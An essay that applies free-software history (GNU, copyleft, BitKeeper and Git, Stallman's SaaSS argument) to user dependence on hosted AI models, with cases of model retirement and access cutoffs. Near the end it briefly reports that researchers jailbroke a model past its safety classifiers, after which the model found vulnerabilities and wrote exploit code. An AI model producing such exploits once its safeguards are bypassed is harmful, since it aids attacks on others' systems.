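# Dependence on hosted AI models and the precedent of free and open-source software

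## What free software asks for and what a hosted model is

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so a free program can cost money. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, launched a movement for free software in 1983, arguing that people who depend on a program they cannot inspect or change are in the power of whoever can. A hosted AI model is one that people use over a network while someone else runs it and can change it. ChatGPT and Claude, as most people use them, are hosted models. The user sends text to a company's computers and gets text back, but never has a copy of the model. Many people now rely on such models, and some of them have used Stallman's argument to explain what bothers them about that.

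### The printer and the GNU Project

In the 1970s Stallman worked at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where programmers routinely shared source code, the form in which people write programs. Computers run a translated form, the binary, a long series of numbers that almost nobody can read. Such sharing of source code was ordinary at the time. Kelkar (2026) notes in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that computer makers often supplied it with the machine because customers did much of their own programming.

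The lab's old printer often jammed. Stallman could not stop the jams, but he could change the program that ran the printer so that everyone with a job in the queue got a message to go and fix it. Then Xerox donated a much faster laser printer, which also jammed. Its software came only as binary files, so he could not add the message. According to *Free as in Freedom* (Williams, 2002), a biography of Stallman, he later visited a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on the printer's software and asked for the source code. The researcher refused because he had promised Xerox not to hand out copies.

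The evidence for this scene is thinner than its fame suggests. It rests on Stallman's memory, and Robert Sproull, the person most likely to have refused him, told Williams that he had no recollection of the incident. Retellings also tend to shorten the story. *AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again*, an essay by a software developer, says that Xerox turned Stallman down, but Stallman told Williams that he never bothered to ask Xerox. The difference has some bearing on the argument, because Stallman was angry that a contract had obliged a fellow programmer to say no.

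The lab's own community was falling apart by then. Stallman recalls in *The GNU Project* that a spin-off company hired away nearly all of the lab's programmers in 1981, and that the next year the administrators chose a proprietary operating system for its new computer. On 27 September 1983 he announced that he would write a complete free operating system called GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". It would be compatible with Unix, a widely used proprietary system, so that Unix users could switch easily. He explained in *Initial Announcement* (Stallman, 1983) that he could not in good conscience sign a nondisclosure agreement or a software licence. He left his job in January 1984 so that MIT could not claim to own the work, and in 1985 he founded a charity, the Free Software Foundation, to fund more of it. In 1992 programmers combined the GNU tools with Linux, a kernel (the core of an operating system)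 that Linus Torvalds had started, and the combination now runs much of the internet.

### Four freedoms

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* gives the movement's definition, which consists of four freedoms numbered from 0. The movement listed only three until around 1990, when it noticed that it had left out the most basic one and added it as freedom 0.

Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. A hospital and a casino can run the same free spreadsheet without asking or telling the developer. Freedom 1 is the freedom to study how the program works and change it, which requires the source code. Stallman could do this with the old printer's software but not with the new one's. Freedom 2 is the freedom to pass on exact copies. If a friend sees a program on your screen and asks for it, you may give her a copy. Freedom 3 is the freedom to pass on changed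 copies. Stallman once took a networking program from Harvard's computer lab and adapted it for MIT. A programmer at an engineering firm borrowed the result and added features, which Stallman then added to MIT's version.

Freedoms 0 and 1 let a single user control a program, and freedoms 2 and 3 let a group do so together. An obvious objection is that most people cannot program and so gain nothing from a right to change code. The movement answers that group control lets them use a version someone else has repaired. The developer's essay on AI agents adds that a coding agent can now read and alter a program for a person who has never written a line of code, as long as the source code is available.

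Two seemingly minor details of the definition matter a good deal for hosted models. First, the freedoms must be permanent, so a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence of a user who has done nothing wrong. Second, nobody has to give out copies. Stallman argues in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that a person who writes a program and uses it privately wrongs no one, because the freedoms belong to people who have a copy. Customers of a hosted model have no copy, so Stallman needed a further argument to cover computing on other people's servers.

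### Copyleft

A program can be released as free software and still reach most of its users as proprietary software. MIT released the X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, under a licence that let anyone do nearly anything with it. Computer companies added it to their proprietary versions of Unix and shipped it only as binaries, under nondisclosure agreements, so most people who used X had none of the freedoms that MIT had granted.

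Stallman's remedy was copyleft. The author keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission to copy, change and redistribute the program on one condition: whoever passes it on, changed or not, must pass on the same freedoms. Copyright law makes this condition enforceable, since a company that ignores it has no permission to distribute the program. Most GNU software carries the condition in its licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes a programmer who improves a copylefted program at work, and whose employer wants to sell the improved version as a closed product. When the employer learns that this would be illegal, it usually releases the improvement as free software rather than throw it away.

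The duty attaches to passing copies on. Someone who changes a copylefted program and keeps the result private owes nobody anything.

### Free software and open source

In January 1998 Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, announced that it would publish its browser's source code. A small group met in California early the next month to make the most of the publicity, and came away with a new name for free software: "open source". (The Open Source Initiative (2006), the body that grew out of the meeting, dates it to 3 February. Christine Peterson, who thought of the name, dates it to the 5th.)

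Accounts of the motive also differ. Peterson writes in *How I coined the term 'open source'* that the problem with the name "free software" was that newcomers thought "free" referred to price, and that politics was not a factor. The Open Source Initiative's own history is franker about politics. It says the group wanted to persuade people on practical, business grounds and to distinguish its approach from a philosophically and politically charged label.

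The terms "free software" and "open source" cover almost the same programs, but open source is a claim about what works, while free software is a claim about what users are owed. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman illustrates the difference with a closed program that works extremely well. An open source enthusiast is surprised, because open development should have produced the better program, and asks for a copy. A free software activist admires the program but declines it and looks for a free replacement.

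People who cite "the precedent of open source" against hosted models need to say which of these claims they are making. The practical claim needs evidence that dependence on hosted models has left people worse off, and a cheap, reliable and excellent hosted model would greatly weaken it. Such a model would not affect the ethical claim, but that claim asks people to give up a better tool on principle, which most computer users have never agreed to do. Kelkar thinks the history should worry today's advocates of open models. He argues that the original movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers, and that today's advocates agree on means but want quite different things from them.

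### What happens to one request

Stallman illustrates a server with a translation service. The user sends English text and gets Spanish text back, so the server's operator controls the translating. A hosted AI model has the same basic arrangement, with more components on the server.

When someone types a question into a chat service, the operator's computers first check the account to see who is asking, whether that person has paid, how much they have already used the service that day and perhaps which country they are in. The operator can refuse the request on any of these grounds. Filters, which are often smaller models, may then check whether the operator allows the request, and can block it before it reaches the main model.

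The operator then puts hidden instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the user's text. They may run to several pages, and they set the model's tone, what it should refuse and which tools it may use. A business that builds a product on another company's model usually writes its own instructions, so its customers depend on both companies and may not know which one supplies the model.

The operator also chooses which model gets the text, and the name the user selects may not identify that model exactly. A name can refer to one version this month and a revised one the next, and some services send easy questions to a cheaper model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes, in a comparison of scores and prices, that the figures for Fable 5, a closed model made by Anthropic, are for a deployed system with fallbacks, meaning other models that can answer in place of the main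 one.

Only now does the model itself do any work. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It multiplies and adds these numbers together with the model's weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

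Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. A low T puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high T spreads it more widely. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The answer therefore depends on the weights, all of the text, including the hidden instructions, and settings such as T. The operator can change any of these, and the user will see only a different answer.

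The filters may check the answer before the user sees it. The operator can log the question, the answer, the time and the account. Its policies and the law determine how long it keeps the logs, who reads them and whether it uses them to train a later model. Stallman adds that a state can force a server operator to show it the data.

### Weights

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. A training program starts with random values, has the model predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made each prediction better. The final weights hold nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another of the same design. They are stored in a file, which takes up 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The program that runs the model is tiny by comparison.

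The maker of a closed model does not publish its weights, so only the maker and its chosen partners can run it. Other people can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A hosted model can be either kind, since many companies run open-weight models on their servers and sell access to them. Once other people have copies of a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, which helps users avoid dependence but makes misuse harder to stop.

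Open weights are much less than open source. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fuller releases do exist. Mozilla mentions in its introduction a Swiss public consortium that published a model's weights, data and training code together.

A file of model weights resembles a binary in that both are long series of numbers that a computer handles easily and a person can barely read. But the printer's binary came from readable source code, which the researcher at Carnegie Mellon could have handed over, and a model's maker has no such text to hand over. The maker has the training data and the training code, which explain how the numbers came about but don't spell out what any of them does. Kooyman and Siewicz, two officers of the Free Software Foundation, write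 in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* that there is "no equivalent" of source code for the parts of a model that are not software.

The GNU definition of source code is the form that developers prefer to work in when they make changes. For a model, that form depends on the change. To make a model write in a particular house style, a developer would train the existing weights a little further, as the maker would. Producing a model that never learned from a certain set of documents requires the training data and retraining from the beginning. Kooyman and Siewicz want users to have the means to do both, and would require free training data. They leave open whether it is morally justifiable to use a model whose training data is unavailable. Very few people could pay to retrain a large model, whereas almost anyone can rebuild a program from its source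 code on an ordinary computer.

### The claim

In 2026 technologists, companies and campaigners used this history, or its arguments, in the dispute over AI. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, called the present fight the same one on a larger scale. The newsletter article *Free is good* (Secrets of OPM, 2026) used the 1983 announcement to dispute the idea that AI is safest when a few companies keep it locked away. In July, thirty-two technology companies and industry bodies argued that open weights make users less dependent on a single provider, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The campaign statement *Opensource AI Must Win* (TheAhmadOsman, 2026) warned of a world in which people can only rent intelligence. The question is whether an argument about programs that people run on their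 own computers also applies to models that run on someone else's.

Their claim has four parts, and each could be true without the others. The first is about control. The operator of a hosted model can change, restrict or withdraw it, and its users have no say. The second is about auditability, meaning whether anyone outside the company can find out what the model does and whether it has changed. The third is about lock-in, which means staying with a supplier because leaving is too expensive or difficult. The fourth is about the option of running one's own copy, which nobody else can switch off. For example, a business that rents an open-weight model on another company's servers has little control over those servers and no copy of its own, but it can avoid lock-in by moving its work to another host that runs the same weights.

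## How free software dealt with tools and servers it did not control

Free software developers have relied on other people's proprietary tools before. In one well-documented case, the developers of the Linux kernel adopted a program called BitKeeper in 2002. Its owner withdrew free access in 2005, and the developers had a working replacement within weeks. This outcome was better than the movement's warnings suggested, which raises the question of what made it possible. The movement had a harder time with programs that run on other people's servers, which are much closer to hosted AI models.

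### A gift with conditions

Around 2001, Linux kernel developers emailed their changes, called patches, to Linus Torvalds, and he lost some of them. A version control system automates much of this work by recording every change to a set of files, along with who made it and why, and helping to merge changes that people made separately. Torvalds thought none of the free systems were good enough. He preferred BitKeeper, a proprietary system from BitMover, whose founder, Larry McVoy, had designed it partly to keep Torvalds from burning out. According to *No More Free BitKeeper* (Webster, 2005), Torvalds began using it to manage the main version of the kernel in February 2002.

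BitMover sold BitKeeper to companies and gave it to free software projects at no charge, but users got only a binary and had to accept BitMover's conditions. According to *BitKeeper goes open source* (Willis, 2016), these included letting the program send a record of each project's changes to BitMover's servers and not contributing to any other version control system.

That autumn, the *LWN.net Weekly Edition for October 10, 2002*, a digest for Linux developers, printed a clause of the licence that few people had noticed. It denied the licence to anyone who developed or sold a product with "substantially similar capabilities", or one that "in the reasonable opinion of BitMover, competes with the BitKeeper Software", and to anyone whose employer did so. McVoy applied it to Ben Collins, who wrote a kernel driver and also worked on the free version control system Subversion, publicly telling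 him that he was breaking the licence by using BitKeeper. McVoy conceded that punishing people for their employers' products went too far, and he promised to narrow that part. The terms of several hosted AI models now similarly forbid using them to build competing models.

Stallman and McVoy argued on the kernel mailing list about the clause. Stallman paraphrased the spirit of the licence as giving BitKeeper's users no rights, only "temporary privileges that we can revoke". McVoy (2002), in *Bitkeeper outragem, old and new*, answered that competitors could buy a licence, that open source could never pay for developing such a program, and that Stallman should have built a decent system instead of whining.

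The kernel developers had good reasons to put up with BitKeeper. In October 2002, LWN reported that Torvalds was merging patches at a tremendous rate and losing fewer, and that anyone could now follow his work in almost real time. LWN also warned that free access would end if McVoy changed his mind, had an accident or sold the company, but it thought leaving would be easy because BitKeeper let users extract all their data. It was right about that, though Stallman was also right that BitMover could revoke free access.

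### The break in 2005

In July 2003 Stallman called for a free program that could exchange data with BitKeeper, so that kernel developers could start moving away from it. His message, *Bitkeeper* (Stallman, 2003), quoted a warning that BitMover would respond to any such program by changing BitKeeper's protocol (the format in which its programs exchange data) every six months.

Andrew Tridgell, an Australian programmer known for Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows, wrote an open BitKeeper-compatible tool in late February 2005. MIT Technology Review's *Linus's World* (2005) traces the idea to a suggestion by Stallman. Tridgell described the more modest aim of letting people export the kernel's history to other tools. In a note that Boender (2005) reproduces in *Tridge posts Open BitKeeper compatible tool*, he explained that he had never used BitKeeper. He had worked from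 the description of commands that a BitKeeper server gave anyone who connected and typed "help".

Torvalds still thinks that Tridgell broke the rules. He told an interviewer for GitHub's *Git turns 20* (2025) that the licence explicitly forbade reverse engineering. But a licence binds the people who accept it, and Tridgell argued that he never had. McVoy had objections besides the licence. He told St. Pierre, in *BitKeeper and Linux*, that more than 10,000 copies of the kernel's BitKeeper database were in circulation and that a faulty outside tool could spread damage through them. Repairing one earlier accident had cost $35,000, and the free version already cost BitMover about half a million dollars a year. He also thought that a competitor should solve the problem without studying BitMover's solution.

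After weeks of negotiation failed, BitMover announced on 5 April 2005 that it would end the free version, and kernel developers had three months to move. The next day, in *Kernel SCM saga* (SCM means source code management, or version control), Torvalds (2005) told the mailing list that he had already stopped using BitKeeper and asked people not to blame BitMover. He was happy with his three years of using it, which had taught him to track changes more finely and to trust his deputies with larger pieces of work. He told St. Pierre that his main regret was that the split had come a year or two early, before a good free alternative existed.

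In *Thank You, Larry McVoy*, Stallman thanked McVoy for removing a major weakness of the free software community. He argued that by using BitKeeper, the most visible free software project had been telling everyone that a proprietary program is acceptable if it is convenient. He added that if the movement had taken that attitude to Unix in 1984, it would never have built a replacement.

Both men could cite what happened next in support of their views. Torvalds's replacement, Git, drew on what BitKeeper had taught him about how such a tool should work. But by 2005, after he had used BitKeeper for three years, no free alternative was fast enough for the kernel, and he wrote Git only after losing access to BitKeeper.

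### Why the replacement took only weeks

Torvalds gave the dates when a user asked about Git's early history in *Official git repository history?* (Geldenhuys, 2009). He made the first commit, or recorded change, to Git on 7 April 2005. The kernel's first commit in Git followed on 16 April, and the first merge a day later. DevClass' *20 years of Git* (2025) puts the first version at 1,244 lines of code.

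The ten days are a little misleading, because Torvalds told GitHub that he had been thinking about the design for four months before he started to write. Four months may be an overestimate, since McVoy and Tridgell both dated Tridgell's program to late February, about six weeks before Torvalds began. He had also watched other systems fail on a project as large as the kernel. He took care not to copy how BitKeeper worked, so that McVoy could not accuse him of doing what the licence forbade.

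LWN's article *The guts of git* described Git that April as a sort of insurance policy until the developers could find a real system. The leading free candidate, Monotone, was too slow. Torvalds wanted to apply about one patch per second, because he sometimes received 250 at once, and at half a minute each they would take two hours. In the first live test, Git applied 198 patches in under three minutes. But it was awkward to use. It had no single command for recording a change until 30 May, so he had to type out the steps by hand. His first users were expert programmers who put up with this and soon sent him improvements.

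They could also recover their data. Since early 2003 BitMover had kept a running copy of the kernel's history in the format of CVS, an older free system. McVoy (2003) wrote in *BK->CVS (real time mirror)* that he had not foreseen that some people would refuse to run BitKeeper even to get their own data out. He wanted them to have it in a format "not locked into some tool which could be taken away". The copy was incomplete because kernel developers work in parallel and the conversion kept only the longest single path through their changes. That path still had 8,298 recorded points, about 130 times the number of official releases. When Torvalds put the kernel into Git, he left out the history. He wrote in the first commit, *Linux-2.6.12-rc2*, that he had the history but that it would take up 3.2 gigabytes and could wait.

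Two other things made leaving BitKeeper easier. It ran on the developers' own computers, so Torvalds could assure people that it had not gone away and that anyone still using it could send him patches. The older method of emailing patches also still worked, and it had stayed in use because several prominent developers had never accepted BitKeeper's licence.

Users of a hosted model are worse off in most of these respects. They can usually save their own questions and answers, but they have no copy of the model to keep using while they look for a replacement. The biggest difference is the cost of making a substitute. A coding agent can now write a program the size of the first Git in minutes, so replacing BitKeeper would be easier today than it was in 2005. But hardly anyone can afford to train a large model, so users who lose access to one depend on someone else having trained another.

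### Doing one's own computing on someone else's server

BitKeeper took away its users' freedom to study and change a program that they at least possessed. By 2010 many people were doing on websites what they had once done with programs on their own computers, and Stallman published an argument against it in *Boston Review*. He has since revised it as *Who does that server really serve?*. He calls the practice service as a software substitute, or SaaSS. The argument goes roughly like this:

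1. People ought to control their own computing.
2. A task is your own computing if you could, in principle, do it by running a program on your own computer.
3. If someone else's server does the task for you, you have no copy of the program, so you cannot find out what it really does or change it.
4. So you should not use someone else's server for such a task.

Stallman supports the third step by comparing a server with the worst kind of proprietary program. Some proprietary programs secretly send users' data to the maker, while a server needs no secret code because users have to send it their data to get anything done. Some proprietary systems also have a back door through which the maker can install changes without asking. A server's operator can likewise change its software at any time, and users may never notice. Stallman grants that operators should be able to do this, since the computers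 are theirs, but he objects that the user is in the same position as if she had run a program with spyware and a back door.

The second step limits the argument to fewer services than one might think. Translating your text or editing your photo on a website is SaaSS, because a program on your own computer could do it. Publishing a blog or posting on a social network is communication, which no program on an isolated computer could replace. Editing Wikipedia contributes to Wikipedia's computing, and you and the shop carry out a purchase jointly. Searching the web is not SaaSS either, because you did not supply the collection being searched, but using someone else's server to provide the search function for your own website is. A single service can be SaaSS for some uses and not for others, as on Instagram, where altering a picture is SaaSS but posting it is not.

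Stallman treats a rented server as yours if you decide what software runs on it, even though it stands in someone else's building. He says your data is less safe there than at home, but that this is a separate problem.

Most people would question the first step. Someone who could do her own tax return may prefer an accountant, and few people think the accountant wrongs her by doing the sums where she can't see them. Stallman allows that it may be fine to trust a friend's server for some jobs, which suggests that much of the harm comes from giving control to someone you have no good reason to trust. If so, contracts and inspections could reduce it. Stallman answers that a contract protects you only if you could detect a breach and could realistically sue, and that companies write their contracts to permit a great deal. This is a serious reply, but it depends on facts about contracts and inspection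 that could change, so it does not show that the arrangement is wrong in every case.

### The Affero GPL and the Franklin Street Statement

The GPL requires people to share source code only if they pass on copies of the program, and a web service passes on none. A company can therefore improve a GPL program and let a million people use the improved version through a website without showing any of them the code.

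The GNU Affero General Public License adds one requirement to the GPL. The company Affero introduced the idea in 2002, and the Free Software Foundation published the current version in November 2007. Under section 13, if someone modifies the program and lets people use the modified version over a network, that version must prominently offer those users its source code at no charge. For example, a firm that adapts an Affero-licensed translation program for its website must offer the adapted code to every visitor, and a visitor with the skill can then run the same program on her own machine.

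An operator who runs the program unmodified has no obligations under section 13 of the licence, and a visitor who obtains the code still has no say over the website. In *free services* (Stallman, 2024), a message to the Emacs developers, Stallman imagines that you and John run the same free program. Each of you can change your own copy, but you cannot change what John's server does. You could try to set up a similar server, but it would take a lot of work, and you might not have John's settings, scripts and data.

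Stallman refuses to call any service free or nonfree. In *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues*, he argues that a program is like a recipe, which you can copy, while a service is like someone's cooking. Running free programs on a server keeps the operator from being controlled by someone else's proprietary software, but it doesn't benefit the server's users. He still recommends the Affero GPL for server programs because it lets other people set up their own servers.

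Source code is also less informative for a hosted model than for ordinary software. A company could publish all the code that runs its model and keep the weights private. Users would learn what calculations the server performs but would not have the weights it uses.

Other people in the movement looked for conditions under which using a service might be acceptable. In July 2008 a group convened by the Free Software Foundation published the Franklin Street Statement on Freedom and Network Services. It asked developers to use the Affero GPL and to build alternatives that did not depend on one central server. It asked operators to run free software, publish their changes to it, and let users take their data away in usable formats. It asked users to think carefully before doing their work on someone else's computer, and to run free software on their own computers where they could.

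The Statement has no legal force, but its request about data addresses what helped the kernel developers in 2005. Stallman was lukewarm about the Statement, writing that it "made a stab at" the issues, which nobody yet fully understands.

### Language models on the Emacs list

People began to apply the SaaSS argument to AI before most of the public had used a chatbot. In *GitHub is my copilot*, a July 2021 comment on LWN, IanKelling (2021) classed GitHub's coding assistant Copilot as SaaSS. Another reader replied that the label did not cover the whole problem, because even if Copilot were entirely free software, he could not afford the storage and machines to retrain its model.

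In August 2023, developers of Emacs, the text editor Stallman wrote for GNU, were discussing a package that would connect it to large language models. Stallman wrote that models on servers are all SaaSS, and that SaaSS is "always unjust". Radchenko (2023), in *[NonGNU ELPA] New package*, disagreed in part. Some of the more powerful models needed at least 64 gigabytes of memory, which many people's computers did not have. For those people, he argued, a hosted model was an ordinary service and did not substitute for a program they could run, provided the model had a free licence, so that anyone who bought the hardware could run the same model at home.

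Three days later Stallman agreed that some models might be practical to run only on a server. He called this unfortunate, but said it did not change the injustice and was no reason to stop criticising such services.

Stallman has the better argument about the definition. His test is whether you could in principle do the task on your own computer, even if you can't get the program today. Under Radchenko's condition, you could do so by buying a larger computer, so the service is a substitute for running your own copy.

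On the ethics, though, Radchenko's point is stronger than "always unjust" allows. Suppose one person uses a freely licensed model that several companies host, and another uses a closed hosted model. If the host raises its prices or quietly changes the model, the first person can switch hosts or buy the hardware to run it herself, while the second can only complain or stop using the model. A rule that condemns both arrangements equally is little help in choosing between them. Stallman's own principles also allow another option, which he did not mention in his reply. By his rule about rented servers, someone who rents a large machine and installs a free model on it is doing her own computing. Renting such a machine costs money and takes some skill, but it is much easier than owning one.

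The word "all" is also a problem, because by Stallman's own method one chat service could be SaaSS in one message and something else in the next. He exempts web search because users look through a collection they did not supply. Asking a model to tidy up your letter is plainly your own computing, but asking it when a treaty was signed is closer to consulting a reference work, especially if the service looks the answer up online.

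Radchenko's exception applies only to models with a free licence, so it does not cover the most capable hosted models, which are closed. Both men's arguments imply that someone who uses one of these models to translate a contract or repair a program has given up control and has no copy to fall back on.

### What the movement won and what it lost

Free software became most of the infrastructure that other people's services run on. By November 2017, Linux ran on all 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Free software needs free tools* that Wikipedia's production systems run entirely on open source software. By 2016, Git dominated version control so thoroughly that BitMover published BitKeeper's source code. According to Willis, McVoy explained that Git and the website GitHub had all the market share and that competing with them had proved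 too hard. Torvalds, who had written Git only to get back to work on the kernel, told GitHub that his daughter's computer science department knew him better for Git than for Linux.

These victories came where the people choosing the software could install and repair it themselves. Free software did much worse with services that people use directly, even within free software projects. Brockmeier reports on a talk by Jan Ainali, who does contract work for the Swedish chapter of the Wikimedia movement. Ainali pointed out that Wikimedia runs open source servers but designs with the proprietary program Figma, records its conference talks with Zoom and publishes them on YouTube. This is one speaker's account, not a survey, but if organisations that care this much about free software still rely on proprietary services, the general public is unlikely to do better.

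Free software can also spread without giving its users much control. Android phones use the Linux kernel, but Stallman says that someone else can remotely install changes on nearly all phones.

Torvalds designed Git so that every copy of a project is complete and no copy is special, yet most developers put their projects on GitHub, a proprietary website that Microsoft bought in 2018. In a talk reported by Superuser, a magazine for open source developers, the University of Washington researcher Benjamin Mako Hill argued that the community had repeated its mistake with BitKeeper. Like BitKeeper, GitHub is free of charge for open source projects, can monitor its users through a central server, keeps most of its server code secret and can cut anyone off without warning. Organic Maps, a free map application, lost its access to GitHub, for example, presumably because some of its contributors appeared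 to be Russian and GitHub has to obey American law.

Hill concluded that people who build free software must reject proprietary tools from the start, a stricter rule than the movement itself had followed. SICPers' *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies* points out that the first GNU programs were written with proprietary tools and ran on proprietary versions of Unix, because no free system existed. The GNU developers could do this without becoming dependent because they were working to replace the system they were using. The kernel developers of 2002 had no such plan and were waiting for somebody else to write something better.

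GitHub is nonetheless a milder form of dependence than BitKeeper was, because each developer already has a full copy of the code and its history. The features GitHub has added around the code, such as the lists of reported bugs, are hard to move. Torvalds said in 2025 that every hosting site keeps its own version of these, partly to keep users who could otherwise leave easily. Some projects plan for a possible move. A maintainer of HAProxy, a program that spreads traffic among servers, wrote in response to Brockmeier's article that his project uses GitHub as if the project were going to leave tomorrow. When its developers fix a bug, they write the full explanation into the Git history instead of citing a numbered report on GitHub, because the report might one day disappear.

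## Who can withdraw a hosted model

The control argument, in its simplest form, is that whoever runs the servers can switch a hosted model off, and users cannot switch it back on. Users who lose a hosted model keep, at most, a record of old conversations, whereas a project that loses its GitHub account still has its code.

People lost access to models in 2025 and 2026 when companies retired them to make way for newer ones, closed particular customers' accounts or refused to serve whole countries. In June 2026 a United States government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for everyone.

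### Retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run since the original ChatGPT (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from the menu. Willison (2025), a programmer and AI blogger, noted that users got no notice period and that GPT-5 would answer in their old GPT-4o conversations.

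Many users protested under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. He also pledged to give "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the warmth and creativity people had missed. OpenAI then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

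OpenAI's own rules for business customers suggest that fifteen days was not plenty of notice. These customers use its models through an API, which lets one company's programs use another's. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. It can withdraw only preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises against relying on those for critical work. ChatGPT's subscribers therefore got about as much warning as a business gets for an experimental preview. OpenAI can also shorten the six-month notice if "safety or compliance concerns" require it.

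Business customers also lose access to their models eventually. OpenAI scheduled the first API version of GPT-4o to shut down on 23 October 2026 and the first version of GPT-5 on 11 December, sixteen months after its release. Some customers paid to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and they lose the result when OpenAI retires the original model. They still have their examples, but the fine-tuned weights are on OpenAI's servers.

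Users may also be unable to get back the exact model they were using. OpenAI revised GPT-4o several times and sold the later version to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest. Wu reports that the company had planned to put those improvements into a dated version, which would have stayed fixed. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, and as of August the newest dated version of GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024.

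*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag in August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, including one from a person who used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. About 27% described an attachment to it, often as a friend or companion. Posts that complained of losing the choice of model were also more likely to talk about users' rights. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are presumably the ones who mind most. Wu's collection of 61,846 posts over eight months has the same weakness, so neither study shows how many users cared. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% suggests that the share was small, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

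OpenAI had reasons beyond saving money and staff time. Wu notes that it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If the company was right, GPT-4o was harming some of the people who most wanted to keep it. A supporter of free software would reply that adults should decide for themselves whether to use it. I don't think the retirement settles that disagreement, but OpenAI made the decision for its users.

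A company that keeps a retired model's weights can run the model again later. If it deletes them, the model is lost, because training again on the same data would produce a similar model but not the same one. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Users still can't use a retired model unless Anthropic chooses to run it again, and the promise lapses if the company fails, which is one of the cases a dependent customer would worry about.

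Resellers also set their own schedules for withdrawing models. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) gave Copilot users a month's notice that it would drop six models, four of them Anthropic's.

### Closed accounts and excluded customers

A provider can also end one customer's access to a model while keeping the model running. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is normal in the industry.

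Larry McVoy had invoked the same kind of clause against Ben Collins in 2002. He could tell Collins that he no longer had a licence for BitKeeper, but the program was on Collins's computer, and McVoy might have had to go to court to stop him using it. Anthropic did not need a court, because a company that hosts a model both sets the terms and controls access. A customer who thinks the company has misread its own terms has to argue the point after losing access.

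A provider can also exclude users by country. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms in countries it does not support, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A free software licence cannot include such a condition, because it must grant Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Anthropic's reasons concerned national security, and many supporters of free software would accept them, but the affected companies had no say in the decision.

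### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

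Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, but accounts differ from there. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who described the jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

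Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The company ran these tests in its own defence, but it named the models. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument about this technique, but its evidence does not rule out that officials had other worries.

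At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not restrict American citizens. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

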